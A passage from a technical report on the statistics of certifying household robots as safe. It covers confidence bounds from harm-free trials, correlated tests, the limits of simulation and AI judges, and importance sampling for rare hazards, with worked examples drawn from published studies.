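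Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, assume that the failure rate within each situation is the same in testing and in use, and that only the mix of situations differs. Their examples are systems that shut down nuclear reactors, but the method works for robots too.

Suppose a company has 1,000 clean runs in a kitchen and 10 near stairs. Pooling them gives 1,010 clean runs and a bound of 0.3%. The robot will work equally in both places, however, so its harm rate in use is half the kitchen rate plus half the stairs rate. To find the bound, the company looks for the worst pair of rates that still gives the whole clean record at least a 5% chance:

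(1 − kitchen rate)^1,000 × (1 − stairs rate)^10 ≥ 0.05

Even a small harm rate in the kitchen would make 1,000 clean runs there unlikely, while a high rate on the stairs is compatible with 10 clean runs. The worst case therefore puts all the harm on the stairs, where the rate could be as high as 25.9%. The robot spends half its time there, so the bound on its overall harm rate is 12.9%, about 43 times the pooled figure.

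Bishop and Povyakalo also give a simpler formula that is always at least as cautious. The company divides each situation's share of use by its number of clean runs and multiplies the largest result by 3. For the stairs, 0.5 divided by 10 is 0.05, so the bound is 15%. The simpler formula is less accurate when the worst situation has very few runs, as it does here.

In effect, the company has only 20 relevant runs, 10 on the stairs and 10 in the kitchen. The other 990 kitchen runs don't lower the bound. Another 490 failure-free runs near stairs would bring the bound back to 0.3%.

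In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a protection system passes 3,000 tests without failure, spread over five kinds of demand. Only six tests, or 0.2%, cover the rarest kind. If the mix of demands in use matches the mix in the tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest kind instead makes up 10.2% of demands in use, the bound rises to 4.0%, or 5.1% by the simple formula.

They recommend running extra tests in case a situation is more common than expected. The company multiplies the possible excess in that situation's share by the total number of tests, and adds that many tests of the situation. In the example, a possible excess of ten percentage points means 300 extra tests. Adding them only to the rarest situation leaves a worst case of about 2.3 times the original bound, because one of the others could also be more common than expected. Adding 300 to each of the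 five situations requires 50% more testing, but keeps the original bound whichever one turns out to be more common.

A maker of household robots has a harder problem because the mix of situations differs from home to home. Some homes have no stairs, and others have three flights. For the bound to hold in any home, each situation needs as many clean runs as if it were the only one the robot faced. A claim of less than one harm per 1,000 tasks would then need 3,000 clean runs on stairs, 3,000 with hot liquids and so on.

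If the company never tests a situation, the test record sets no limit on the harm rate there, so the bound must include that situation's full share of the robot's tasks. Suppose the robot does 2% of its tasks in bathrooms, where it has no test runs, and the rest in the kitchen, where it has 1,000 clean runs. The bound is 2% for the bathrooms plus 0.29% for the kitchen. The 2% assumes that the robot harms someone on every bathroom visit, which is absurd, but the company needs evidence beyond the kitchen runs to rule it out.

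Averaging the situations in the wrong way can make the bound too low. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which squares each situation's share, divides by that situation's number of tests, adds up the results and multiplies by 3. It gives 0.2% for the protection system, where the true bound is 4.0%, and 7.6% for the kitchen and stairs, where the true bound is 12.9%.

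### Long runs on one robot or in one home

The formula for a changed mix also works for continuous operation, with clean hours in place of clean runs. Suppose a robot has worked for 3,000 hours without harm, 15 of them on stairs, and will spend 5% of its time on stairs in its next home. Multiplying 3 by 0.05/15 gives an upper bound of one harm event per 100 hours, ten times the bound from the pooled 3,000 hours.

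Trials within a long run can also be related. Bishop and Povyakalo consider independence a fair assumption for a reactor protection system, because operators normally reset it after each shutdown and the software always starts from the same state. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure per 1,000 demands. A household robot, however, goes from one task to the next with the same worn joints, smudged camera and stored notes, so whatever made one task dangerous may still be there in the next.

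Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous test failed. If p is the overall harm rate and f is the chance that one harm follows directly after another, the probability of n clean tasks in a row is:

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − f)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

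When f equals p, the tasks are independent and the expression becomes (1 − p)^n. When f is 1, the probability of no failures is 1 − p no matter how many tasks the robot completes, so the whole run counts as one trial. The table gives the bound after 1,000 failure-free tasks.

| Chance that a harm directly follows a harm | Average number of harms in a row | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the harm rate (independent) | 1 | 0.30% |
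| 50% | 2 | 0.59% |
| 90% | 10 | 2.9% |
| 99% | 100 | 22% |
| 100% | no end | 95% |

Except in the most extreme rows, the record still limits the rate at which new streaks of harm begin to about 0.3% per task. The harm rate is higher because each streak contains several harms. If the family unplugs the robot after the first injury, most of the later harms never happen. The model is more worrying for harms that people don't immediately trace to the robot, such as food poisoning from a badly cleaned chopping board.

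Salako and Zhao warn that ignoring even slight correlations can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a companion paper from 2022, argues that at least some doubt about independence is justified in many situations.

Homes matter in the same way as scenarios. If 100 robots run nonstop in 100 homes for a year and harm nobody, they accumulate 876,000 harm-free hours, which gives a pooled bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. But they have been tried in only 100 homes. If just under 3% of all homes had a feature that made the robot dangerous, such as a loose rug at the top of the stairs, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 100 had it. If the robot injured someone every week in such homes, the average harm rate over all homes would be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, some 50 times the pooled bound. Another harm-free year in the same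 homes would not lower the 3% limit on the share of dangerous homes, but a harm-free year in 100 new homes would halve it.

### Estimating the correlation

If a test produces some harms, estimating ρ is straightforward. The tester calculates the overall harm rate p, then looks at every scenario with a harm and calculates c, the harm rate among its other variants. Putting p and c into the formula for ρ gives the estimate.

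When the record contains no harms, p is zero and c is undefined. Fitting the beta-binomial model doesn't help, because a harm rate of zero fits a clean record perfectly whatever the value of ρ. At any harm rate above zero, a higher ρ makes a clean record more likely, so the data can never justify choosing a low ρ.

The tester can instead estimate the correlation from less severe, more common events, such as spills, emergency stops, or moments when the gripper came within a few centimetres of a child's hand. Suppose 2% of the 9,900 clean runs included a near miss, and in scenarios where one variant had a near miss, 12% of the other variants did too. The correlation between near misses is then (0.12 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.1. If injuries are equally correlated, the bound on the harm rate is 0.22%.

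Injuries may cluster less or more than near misses do. If one near miss in ten turns into an injury purely by chance, the correlation between injuries is only about 0.01, and the bound falls to 0.057%. If injuries depend on something the scenario fixes, such as whether a child is sitting next to the hob, the correlation may be higher than for near misses. At a correlation of 0.5, the bound would be 1.1%. The tester can get some idea of which is more likely by checking whether the correlation rises or falls with the severity of the events.

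Pluto and Tasche had no defaults from which to estimate a correlation, so they took theirs from a banking rule, but robot testing has no such rule. Kaur's reporting template accepts either an estimate of the correlation from the test or an upper limit on it, along with the exact number of runs, the number of repeats and the unit of counting. She looked at nine public documents about leading AI models, and none reported how far the results depended on one another. A company with no good estimate can set the correlation, ρ, to 1 and count only its scenarios, which gives a bound of 6.4% for the 45 rooms.

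## Can running far more simulation supply the missing trials?

A company that wants to claim fewer than one harm event per million hours needs 3 million harm-free hours, which would take 100 robots 3.4 years. In simulation, 1,000 copies of the robot running at real-time speed would finish in 125 days without putting anyone at risk. Physics simulators can also run much faster than real time, so a computing cluster might simulate more hours than any test fleet could run.

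### How fast simulators run

Modern simulators run thousands of copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor (GPU). *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) timed seven of them on one consumer GPU. In a test where a robot arm moved randomly in steps of 0.01 seconds, the fastest simulator, Genesis, computed 11.1 million steps per second, or about 31 hours of movement every second. At that speed, one GPU would simulate 3 million hours in 27 hours. The slowest of the six simulators that could run the arm would take about three months.

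These times are for simulating the physics of an arm that touches nothing. Genesis ran about 500 times slower when it simulated 27 stacked cubes falling to the floor instead. Madrona, the fastest simulator in the cube test, would need 26 days to simulate 3 million hours.

Soft objects and cameras slow a simulator further. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) reports that its simulator for surgical robots computed 2.03 million steps per second for a cart balancing a pole but only 8,860 for pushing a soft object. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes another widely used simulator, reports that eight GPUs trained an arm to open a drawer at over 1.6 million frames per second without a camera. For tasks that need vision, rendering the camera images usually takes most of the computing time.

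### What the policy adds

A simulated test also has to run the robot's AI model, which is usually slower than the simulator. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *FreshVLA* (2026) reports a median of 85 milliseconds per call on a data-centre GPU, and each call produces 12 steps of movement. If the robot takes 20 steps a second, each call covers 0.6 seconds, so one GPU can run the model about seven times faster than real time.

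Extra checks add computing time. *SentryVLA* (2026), a method that generates several possible actions and selects one, takes 121 milliseconds per call with one candidate and 231 with ten. A language model can add even more time. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the VLA's instructions as the robot works. The system replans 3.6 times a second, and each plan covers a quarter of a second of movement, so the simulation runs slightly slower than real time.

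Some evaluators replace the physics simulator with a *world model*, an AI model that generates the video the robot's cameras would record after each action. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) built one that produces 15.3 frames per second and used it to test eight policies in 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each. The runs simulated 35 hours of robot operation and took about 100 GPU-hours, including the policies' own computing.

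| What the GPU computes | Robot-hours per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for 3 million robot-hours | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of an arm alone (Genesis) | 111,000 | 27 | 2 minutes |
| Physics of 27 falling cubes (Madrona) | 4,800 | 620 | 37 minutes |
| VLA only | 7 | 430,000 | 18 days |
| VLA with a language model | 0.9 | 3.3 million | 139 days |
| World model and policy together | 0.35 | 8.6 million | 358 days |

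The rows come from different GPUs, so the comparison is rough. The VLA figure is also for one scene at a time, and processing several together would probably be faster. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the VLA would cost about $860,000 and the world model about $17 million, either of which a large company could afford.

A faster simulator helps little once the policy is the bottleneck. In *FlashNav* (2026), which trains navigation policies, going from 64 to 1,024 simulated robots made the simulator at least 3.9 times faster, but made training, which includes running and updating the policy, only 1.7 times faster. Calling the policy less often would also reduce computation, as *When to Switch* (2026) points out. But the company would have to sell the robot with the same setting, because a robot that checks its surroundings less often may be more dangerous.

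The company also needs many different scenes, because thousands of runs in one room count as only a few independent trials. Software can now generate some of them. Isaac Lab can import kitchens and homes generated by other programs. Jeon and colleagues used an image-editing model to turn photographs of real robot scenes into spacecraft interiors, operating rooms and mines, and had 746 usable starting scenes after filtering them by hand. However, generating more homes won't test the robot on a hazard the generator never produces, such as a loose rug at the top of the stairs.

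### Rare demands and quick tests

Testers can save much more time if they don't have to simulate every hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers aircraft and other life-critical systems with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

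The wait is so long partly because a flight control system handles about ten inputs a second, and each one is a chance to fail. If R is the time needed to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour in use, t the length of the mission in hours and P the allowed failure probability, the expected test time is:

R × K × t / P

With R fixed at 0.1 seconds, the expected test time falls in proportion to how often the system receives an input.

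| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

These are average times to the first failure, and a failure-free test at 95% confidence takes three times as long. Even so, engineers could test a system that acts once a month in less than two months. Butler and Finelli thought such cases were uncommon. Slow systems usually do more computing per input, which raises R, and testers also need time to decide whether each answer was right. Butler and Finelli also rejected extrapolating from a record of bug fixes as a way around the problem.

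Some household hazards resemble rare demands, such as a toddler reaching for the pan the robot is holding, or someone tripping and falling into the path of its arm. Suppose such a moment occurs once in 100 hours of activity and lasts ten seconds. A harm rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour then allows one harm in 10,000 moments, so the company needs 30,000 harm-free ones. These take 83 hours of simulated time, 36,000 times less than 3 million hours. Even for the robot with the language model, one GPU could simulate them in about four days.

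This calculation depends on how often these moments occur. In a home where they happen every hour, the same 30,000 tests support a claim no stronger than 10⁻⁴ per hour. The company can measure their frequency in real homes, because at one per 100 hours, 10,000 hours of operation would include about 100 of them. Each test must also start from a realistic state, including what the robot is carrying and what its memory contains. The method uses the moments in the proportions in which they occur, whereas importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common and corrects for this afterwards.

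Other hazards have no such trigger. A robot that helps someone out of bed touches them throughout the task, so it could cause harm at any moment, as a flight controller could. Some harms also develop slowly from the robot's own earlier actions. If a robot puts the wrong pills in a box on Monday and someone takes them on Thursday, a ten-second test starting on Thursday would miss the mistake.

### Harms the simulator cannot produce

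The real harm rate is the sum of two parts, one for the harms that the simulator can produce and one for those it cannot:

real harm rate = rate of modelled harms + rate of unmodelled harms

If the simulator produces the harms it models as often as they really occur, n failure-free simulated trials bound the rate of those harms at 3/n. They provide no bound on the rate of harms the simulator doesn't model.

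Response time is one source of harm that a simulator may not model. *RAVEL* (2026) describes two robot benchmarks in which the simulated world pauses while the policy computes its next action. In a real kitchen, a child keeps moving during that time, so a robot that takes a third of a second to react may put a hot pan down on the child's hand. This accident cannot happen in a simulator that pauses.

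Simulated physics can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball down a wooden slope into a stack of 2-centimetre cubes 16 times, then reproduced the experiment in each simulator using measured sizes, weights and friction. In the most accurate simulator, ManiSkill, the cubes ended up an average of 2.5 centimetres from their real positions. In Madrona, the average error was more than two metres because the cubes barely slowed down on the wooden surface. Madrona was the fastest simulator for falling cubes, so a company that chose it for speed would have tested its robot with too little friction.

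Running many copies can also produce differences that look like variety. In Isaac Lab, parallel copies of the same scene with the same random seed ended with their cubes about 4 centimetres apart. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small rounding differences that accumulate during the run. These differences give the company no information about how homes vary.

Only real operation can bound the rate of unmodelled harms. Suppose the company has 3 million harm-free simulated hours and 3,000 harm-free real ones. The simulated hours bound the rate of modelled harms at 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the real hours bound the rate of unmodelled ones at 10⁻³, so the bound on the total is 1.001 × 10⁻³. But the real hours alone bound the rate of all harms, modelled or not, at 10⁻³, so the simulation hasn't lowered the bound.

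The simulated hours help only if the company has some other reason to believe that unmodelled harms make up at most a fraction f < 1 of all harms. The bound on the real harm rate is then the simulated bound divided by 1 − f.

| Largest share of harms the simulator cannot produce | Bound after 3 million clean simulated hours |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
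| 99% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% | none |

The share also changes as engineers improve the robot. Suppose an early version causes eight modelled and two unmodelled harms per million hours, so f is 20%. The engineers then use simulation to find and fix nearly all the modelled harms, leaving 0.1 per million hours. Unmodelled harms are now 95% of the total. If the company still used 20%, it would estimate the harm rate at 0.125 per million hours when the true rate is 2.1, about 17 times higher. A clean simulated record therefore becomes weaker evidence about the remaining harms as engineers get better at using the simulator to fix the modelled ones.

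### What a guarantee from simulation assumes

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, calculate an upper bound on a robot's failure probability from the number of simulated runs and failures. With no failures, the bound is the same as the exact formula behind the rule of three. It does not depend on how complicated the robot is, and it applies to learned simulators.

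The guarantee's two main assumptions are that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the simulator exactly represents the real robot's behaviour, including its random variation. The second assumption is far stronger than any needed for tests on real robots. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions "will never exactly hold in practice".

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager therefore also give a version that allows for an imperfect simulator. The user chooses a number α, the most by which the real failure probability could exceed the simulated one. After n simulated runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound becomes:

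α + 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the ordinary bound plus α. If α is 5%, a million clean runs give a bound of 5.0003%, and a billion give almost exactly 5%. A company that wants to claim one harm per million tasks must therefore know that its simulator understates the real harm rate by less than one in a million. The paper says choosing α may be challenging, and clean simulated runs don't help with that choice.

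The team checked its bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots. It estimated the true values from 10,000 more runs of the same simulators, so the check confirms the statistics but doesn't show that the simulators match reality.

Companies also use simulation to choose between controllers, which weakens the guarantee. If a company tests 20 equally good controllers and publishes the lowest of their 95% bounds, its confidence in that bound may be as low as 36%, because the chosen controller may just have been lucky. Calculating each bound at 99.74% confidence restores 95% confidence in the published one, but it takes about twice as many failure-free runs. Those extra runs are much easier to do in simulation than on real robots.

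### Harms the judge misses

Nobody can watch 3 million hours of simulated video, so software has to decide whether each run caused harm. If the true harm rate is p and the judge catches a fraction s of harms, it reports harms at a rate of s × p. After n runs with no reported harm, the bound is:

3 / (s × n)

A judge that catches a tenth of all harms raises the bound tenfold. If the company knows s, the fraction of harms the judge catches, it can compensate by running 1/s times as much simulation.

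The company can estimate s, the share of harms the judge catches, by testing the judge on staged harms. If the judge catches all 59 harms in such a test, the company can be 95% confident that the judge catches at least 95% of harms like those. But a judge may recognise nearly every fall and no steam burns, and an average s over both kinds would not show this.

World models add another difficulty, because the video they generate can contain errors. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that picks up the right object, which then disappears because of an error in the world model. A judge that only marks success or failure would count this as the robot's failure. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. It checked the wrist camera's view for such errors and used the fixed cameras to score progress from 0 to 5. These scores ranked the eight policies in nearly the same order as tests on real robots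 did, with a rank correlation of 0.970, compared with 0.922 for yes-or-no scoring.

However, ranking policies correctly does not establish their harm rates. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match, though the results are still useful for comparing policies. Jeon and colleagues say their type of model still has trouble keeping objects consistent during sustained contact, when a robot is most likely to hurt someone.

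*SC3-Eval* (2026) stops a generated run when it becomes unreliable, before errors can affect the score. This is sensible for measuring success, but for a safety claim, only the time before the run stops can count as harm-free. The discarded part may be the most dangerous if video models fail most often in unusual situations.

False alarms also matter at this scale. Three million hours contain 360 million 30-second clips. If the judge wrongly reports harm in one clip per thousand, people have to review 360,000 clips, which takes 6,000 hours at a minute each. Tired reviewers may then dismiss a real harm along with the false alarms.

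### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulation can improve a small real test when the company is measuring how often the robot succeeds. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method called SureSim for this purpose. It uses *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that corrects a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of trusted measurements. The testers run n real trials and recreate each one in the simulator, then run N further simulations. The estimate is:

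average simulated score over the N runs + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs

For example, if the robot succeeds in 70% of 2,000 simulations, and its real success rate in the paired trials is 8 percentage points lower than its simulated one, the estimate is 62%. Subtracting the 8 points corrects for the simulator's average error, and the confidence interval allows for the uncertainty in that correction.

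Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They tested whether one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, could handle the other objects. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. By the team's measure of hardware savings, matching that width without simulation would have taken over 25% more real trials.

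In a second experiment, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved about 20% of the real trials. The team then increased the number of simulations to 50,000, but the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. In a third experiment, the correlation was close to zero and simulation gave no benefit.

Badithela and colleagues also compared SureSim with a rival method that gave narrower intervals in some tests. The rival's intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulations grew, so a company could easily mistake their narrowness for progress.

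*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with a method that remains valid if testers check the results after every real run and stop when they like, so they wouldn't need to fix the number of trials in advance. But the method estimates average performance, so it doesn't help with harms that have never occurred.

Suppose 60 paired trials are harm-free both on the real robot and in the simulator, and a million further simulations are harm-free too. The estimated harm rate is zero, but its upper bound must allow for harms that happen in reality and not in simulation. The 60 pairs limit these to 4.9% of trials, the same bound that 60 harm-free real trials give without any simulation.

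SureSim helps estimate success rates because the simulator partly predicts which objects the real robot will drop. In a harm-free record, every real result is the same, so the correlation between simulated and real results can't be calculated. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise treats claims about rare events as a separate problem that needs exposure counts and dedicated validation.

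Tuning a simulator can also hide harms. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. The paired trials correct any resulting bias in the success rate. With no real harms to compare, however, testers would have no way to tell if the same tuning had made a dangerous robot look safe.

Data on real injuries would make the simulated hours more useful. If robots of the same kind had already injured ten people, engineers could rebuild those scenes in the simulator and count how many of the injuries it reproduced. If it reproduced all ten without being tuned to fit them, the company could be 95% confident that the simulator can produce at least 74% of such harms. Under the earlier formula, 3 million clean simulated hours would then support a bound of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, provided that the simulator also produced those harms at the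 right rate and that later changes to the robot had not altered the mix of harms.

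## Can testing that seeks out failures reduce the number of trials?

A company can save runs by testing mainly the situations in which harm is likely, but the share of runs that end in harm will then be far higher than the robot's real harm rate. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each result according to how often its situation occurs in use, relative to how often it is tested.

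### Weighting the results

Suppose a situation x makes up a share P(x) of the robot's tasks in use and a share q(x) of the test runs. Each run in that situation gets the weight:

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

After n runs, the estimated harm rate is:

(1/n) × (sum of the weights of the runs that ended in harm)

If the robot causes harm in a fraction h(x) of its runs in situation x, that situation adds q(x) × w(x) × h(x) to the estimate on average. The q(x) cancels, leaving P(x) × h(x), the situation's real contribution to the harm rate. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any mix of test runs, as long as it includes every situation in which the robot could cause harm.

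For example, suppose a child reaches for the pan the robot is carrying in one task out of 10,000, and the robot scalds the child in 1% of these cases. The harm rate from this cause is 10⁻⁶ per task, so ordinary testing would take 10 million tasks to produce about 10 scalds. If every test run includes a reaching child, a test of 1,000 runs produces about 10 scalds. Reaching children are 10,000 times more common in this test than in use, so each run has a weight of 1/10,000, and the estimated harm rate is 10 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 10⁻⁶. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the same as after 10 scalds in 10 million ordinary tasks.

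Testers can also oversample some kinds of reaches. Suppose nine out of ten reaches come from the front, where the robot usually sees the child, and one comes from behind. The testers run each kind 500 times.

| Kind of reach | Share of tasks in use | Scalds per run | Weight | Average scalds in 500 runs | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
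| From behind | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.5 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is again 10⁻⁶. This test produces three times as many scalds as the first but is hardly more precise, because nearly half the estimate comes from two or three scalds with large weights.

### What a harm-free targeted test supports

If the robot scalds nobody in 1,000 runs with a reaching child, the 95% upper bound on scalds from this cause is 0.3% of reaches, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per task. Ordinary testing would need 10 million harm-free tasks for the same bound.

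The bound covers only harm from that cause. If the robot also drops heavy objects on people's feet once in 50,000 tasks, its total harm rate is more than 60 times the bound, and test runs with a reaching child and a hot pan would not reveal this problem.

The company could list more hazards and test them all. Suppose it lists 20, each present in one task out of 10,000 and never two at once, so that together they cover 0.2% of tasks. If the testers draw 20,000 runs from these hazards in their natural proportions and see no harm, the bound on harms from the whole list is again 3 × 10⁻⁷ per task. Ordinary testing would need 500 times as many runs for the same bound. This factor is 1 divided by the share of tasks that the list covers.

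### Why testers keep some runs ordinary

No list of hazards is certain to be complete, so testers usually draw part of the test from ordinary use. If a share α of the runs targets known dangers and the rest follow the operating profile, the test mix is:

q(x) = α × targeted mix + (1 − α) × P(x)

No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). With half the runs ordinary, the largest weight is 2, and one unexpected harm in 1,000 runs raises the estimate by at most 0.2 percentage points. If only one run in 1,000 were ordinary and the robot caused harm in it, that result would have a weight of almost 1,000 and push the estimate to about 100%.

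Ordinary runs also guard against a search that misses some dangers. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate regions of failure. As failures become rarer, methods that adjust their sampling as they go can easily overlook the third region, which biases the estimate. Danger can also be hard to recognise in advance. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

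But a few hundred ordinary runs are likely to reveal only common surprises. If 500 of them are harm-free, the upper bound on the rate of harms outside the targeted region is still 0.6%. If a robot drops something on a person's foot once in 50,000 tasks, 500 runs have about a 1% chance of revealing it.

### Cruise control and a drone

The exact formula behind the rule of three does not work for weighted results, because they are no longer a simple yes or no. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper bound for them. If Z is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results and N is the number of runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is:

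Z + √(2V × ln 40 / N) + 7 × ln 40 / (3(N − 1)) × 1/(1 − α)

To find the dangerous region, the team trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an outcome and how uncertain the prediction is. The team chose most of the next test points near the predicted border between safe and unsafe conditions, and some at random. It then sampled runs from both the dangerous region and ordinary conditions to calculate the bound.

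One experiment simulated a car with adaptive cruise control that had to brake behind another car. The team took the speeds and distances that were safe if the cars could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then tested them with braking of only 3. Crashes occurred in a thin strip at the edge of this range. A separate run of 100 million ordinary simulations gave a crash rate of 0.845%. Ten times as many runs cut the gap between the bound and the true rate by a factor of almost ten with importance sampling, compared with about three with ordinary sampling.

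In the other experiment, a simulated drone had to stay between 0.92 and 1.5 metres high after its first second of flight. Its true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million runs, the upper bound was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% without it, both at 99.9999% confidence. Ordinary sampling would need very roughly 36 times as many runs to match the tighter bound. The learned region missed some failures, and the team found that targeting 15% of the runs was a good balance.

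These systems failed about once in 100 runs, far too often for a household robot. With no failures, the first two terms of the bound are zero and the third is about 8.6 / (N × (1 − α)). If half of 1,000 harm-free runs are targeted, the bound is 1.7%, nearly six times the 0.3% from 1,000 ordinary runs. This is because the formula covers harms anywhere, including outside the targeted region. The bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for a reaching child is so low only because it excludes harms outside that region.

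### Aggressive traffic for driverless cars

The best-known use of importance sampling on a learned system is in testing driverless cars. Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated traffic based on recordings of human drivers in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Most of the simulated cars drove normally, but at chosen moments one of them made a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test. A neural network set the probability of that move. The team weighted each crash by how likely the same sequence of moves would have been in normal traffic.

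Training such a network is difficult because simulated driving is rarely dangerous. The team therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the dangerous ones, a method it calls dense deep reinforcement learning. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

The table shows how many test runs the team needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

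| Test | Ordinary runs | Targeted runs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

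The real car drove on an empty track among virtual cars. The figures for testing it the ordinary way must have been calculated, since nobody could drive 25 million test runs.

On the two-lane highway, aggressive traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more common but reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of only 2,100. The targeted test needed about 290 crashes to reach the precision that ordinary testing would have reached with about 30, because the crashes' weights were so uneven.

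Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the result of ordinary testing in the same simulated traffic. The tests varied the moving vehicles and the shape of the road but not conditions such as weather. Weighting cannot add harms that the simulator does not produce.

The same group has since extended the method. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes its newer traffic simulator, repeats the claim of a 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold speed-up. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used that simulator to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found that the system stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. However, a system that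 crashes about every 330 miles does not need a method for rare events, because about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would measure its crash rate to within 30%.

An outside group, Capito, Castillo and Weng, tested an earlier version of the method in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024). They ran the published 2021 code 100 times on the same simulated car and got 100 different estimates. One of these tests took nearly 90,000 runs, while the tests of a worse driving system took at most about 4,000. Some variation is normal in any random test, but a regulator can't plan a testing programme without knowing how long a test will take or whether a second laboratory would reach the same result.

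### Legged robots, arms and language models

Researchers have begun to use importance sampling on other robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian et al., 2026) trained a small model to predict which situations would make a robot fail, then used it to collect training data and choose test runs. One test used a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, on uneven ground. Failures included falls, hard collisions and getting stuck. About 120,000 weighted runs gave a failure rate of 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ before the extra training, and the same number gave 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ after it. Ordinary testing of the original robot would take about 2,800 runs, on average, to produce one failure.

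The same team (He and colleagues) also tested a real arm, controlled by a vision-language-action model, on putting a banana on a plate. Over 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate was 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. An ordinary test with five or six failures in 50 trials would give a wider interval, roughly 4% to 23%. But the weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones. The team calculated the interval by resampling the same 50 results, so it cannot account for heavily weighted failures that could have occurred but didn't. The team says its results do not certify safety around people.

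Capito and colleagues compared a learned controller with a conventional one by pushing a simulated two-legged robot while it walked, varying the strength and frequency of the pushes. The learned controller had the higher estimated risk overall, but it looked safer in 35 of the 1,225 possible pairings of a test of one controller with a test of the other. Their own algorithm rounds its estimates so that repeated tests usually agree. With 10,939 runs, it gave the same answer all 35 times for each controller, but the guaranteed margin of error was 20 percentage points, which is far too wide for a harm rate anywhere near one in a million.

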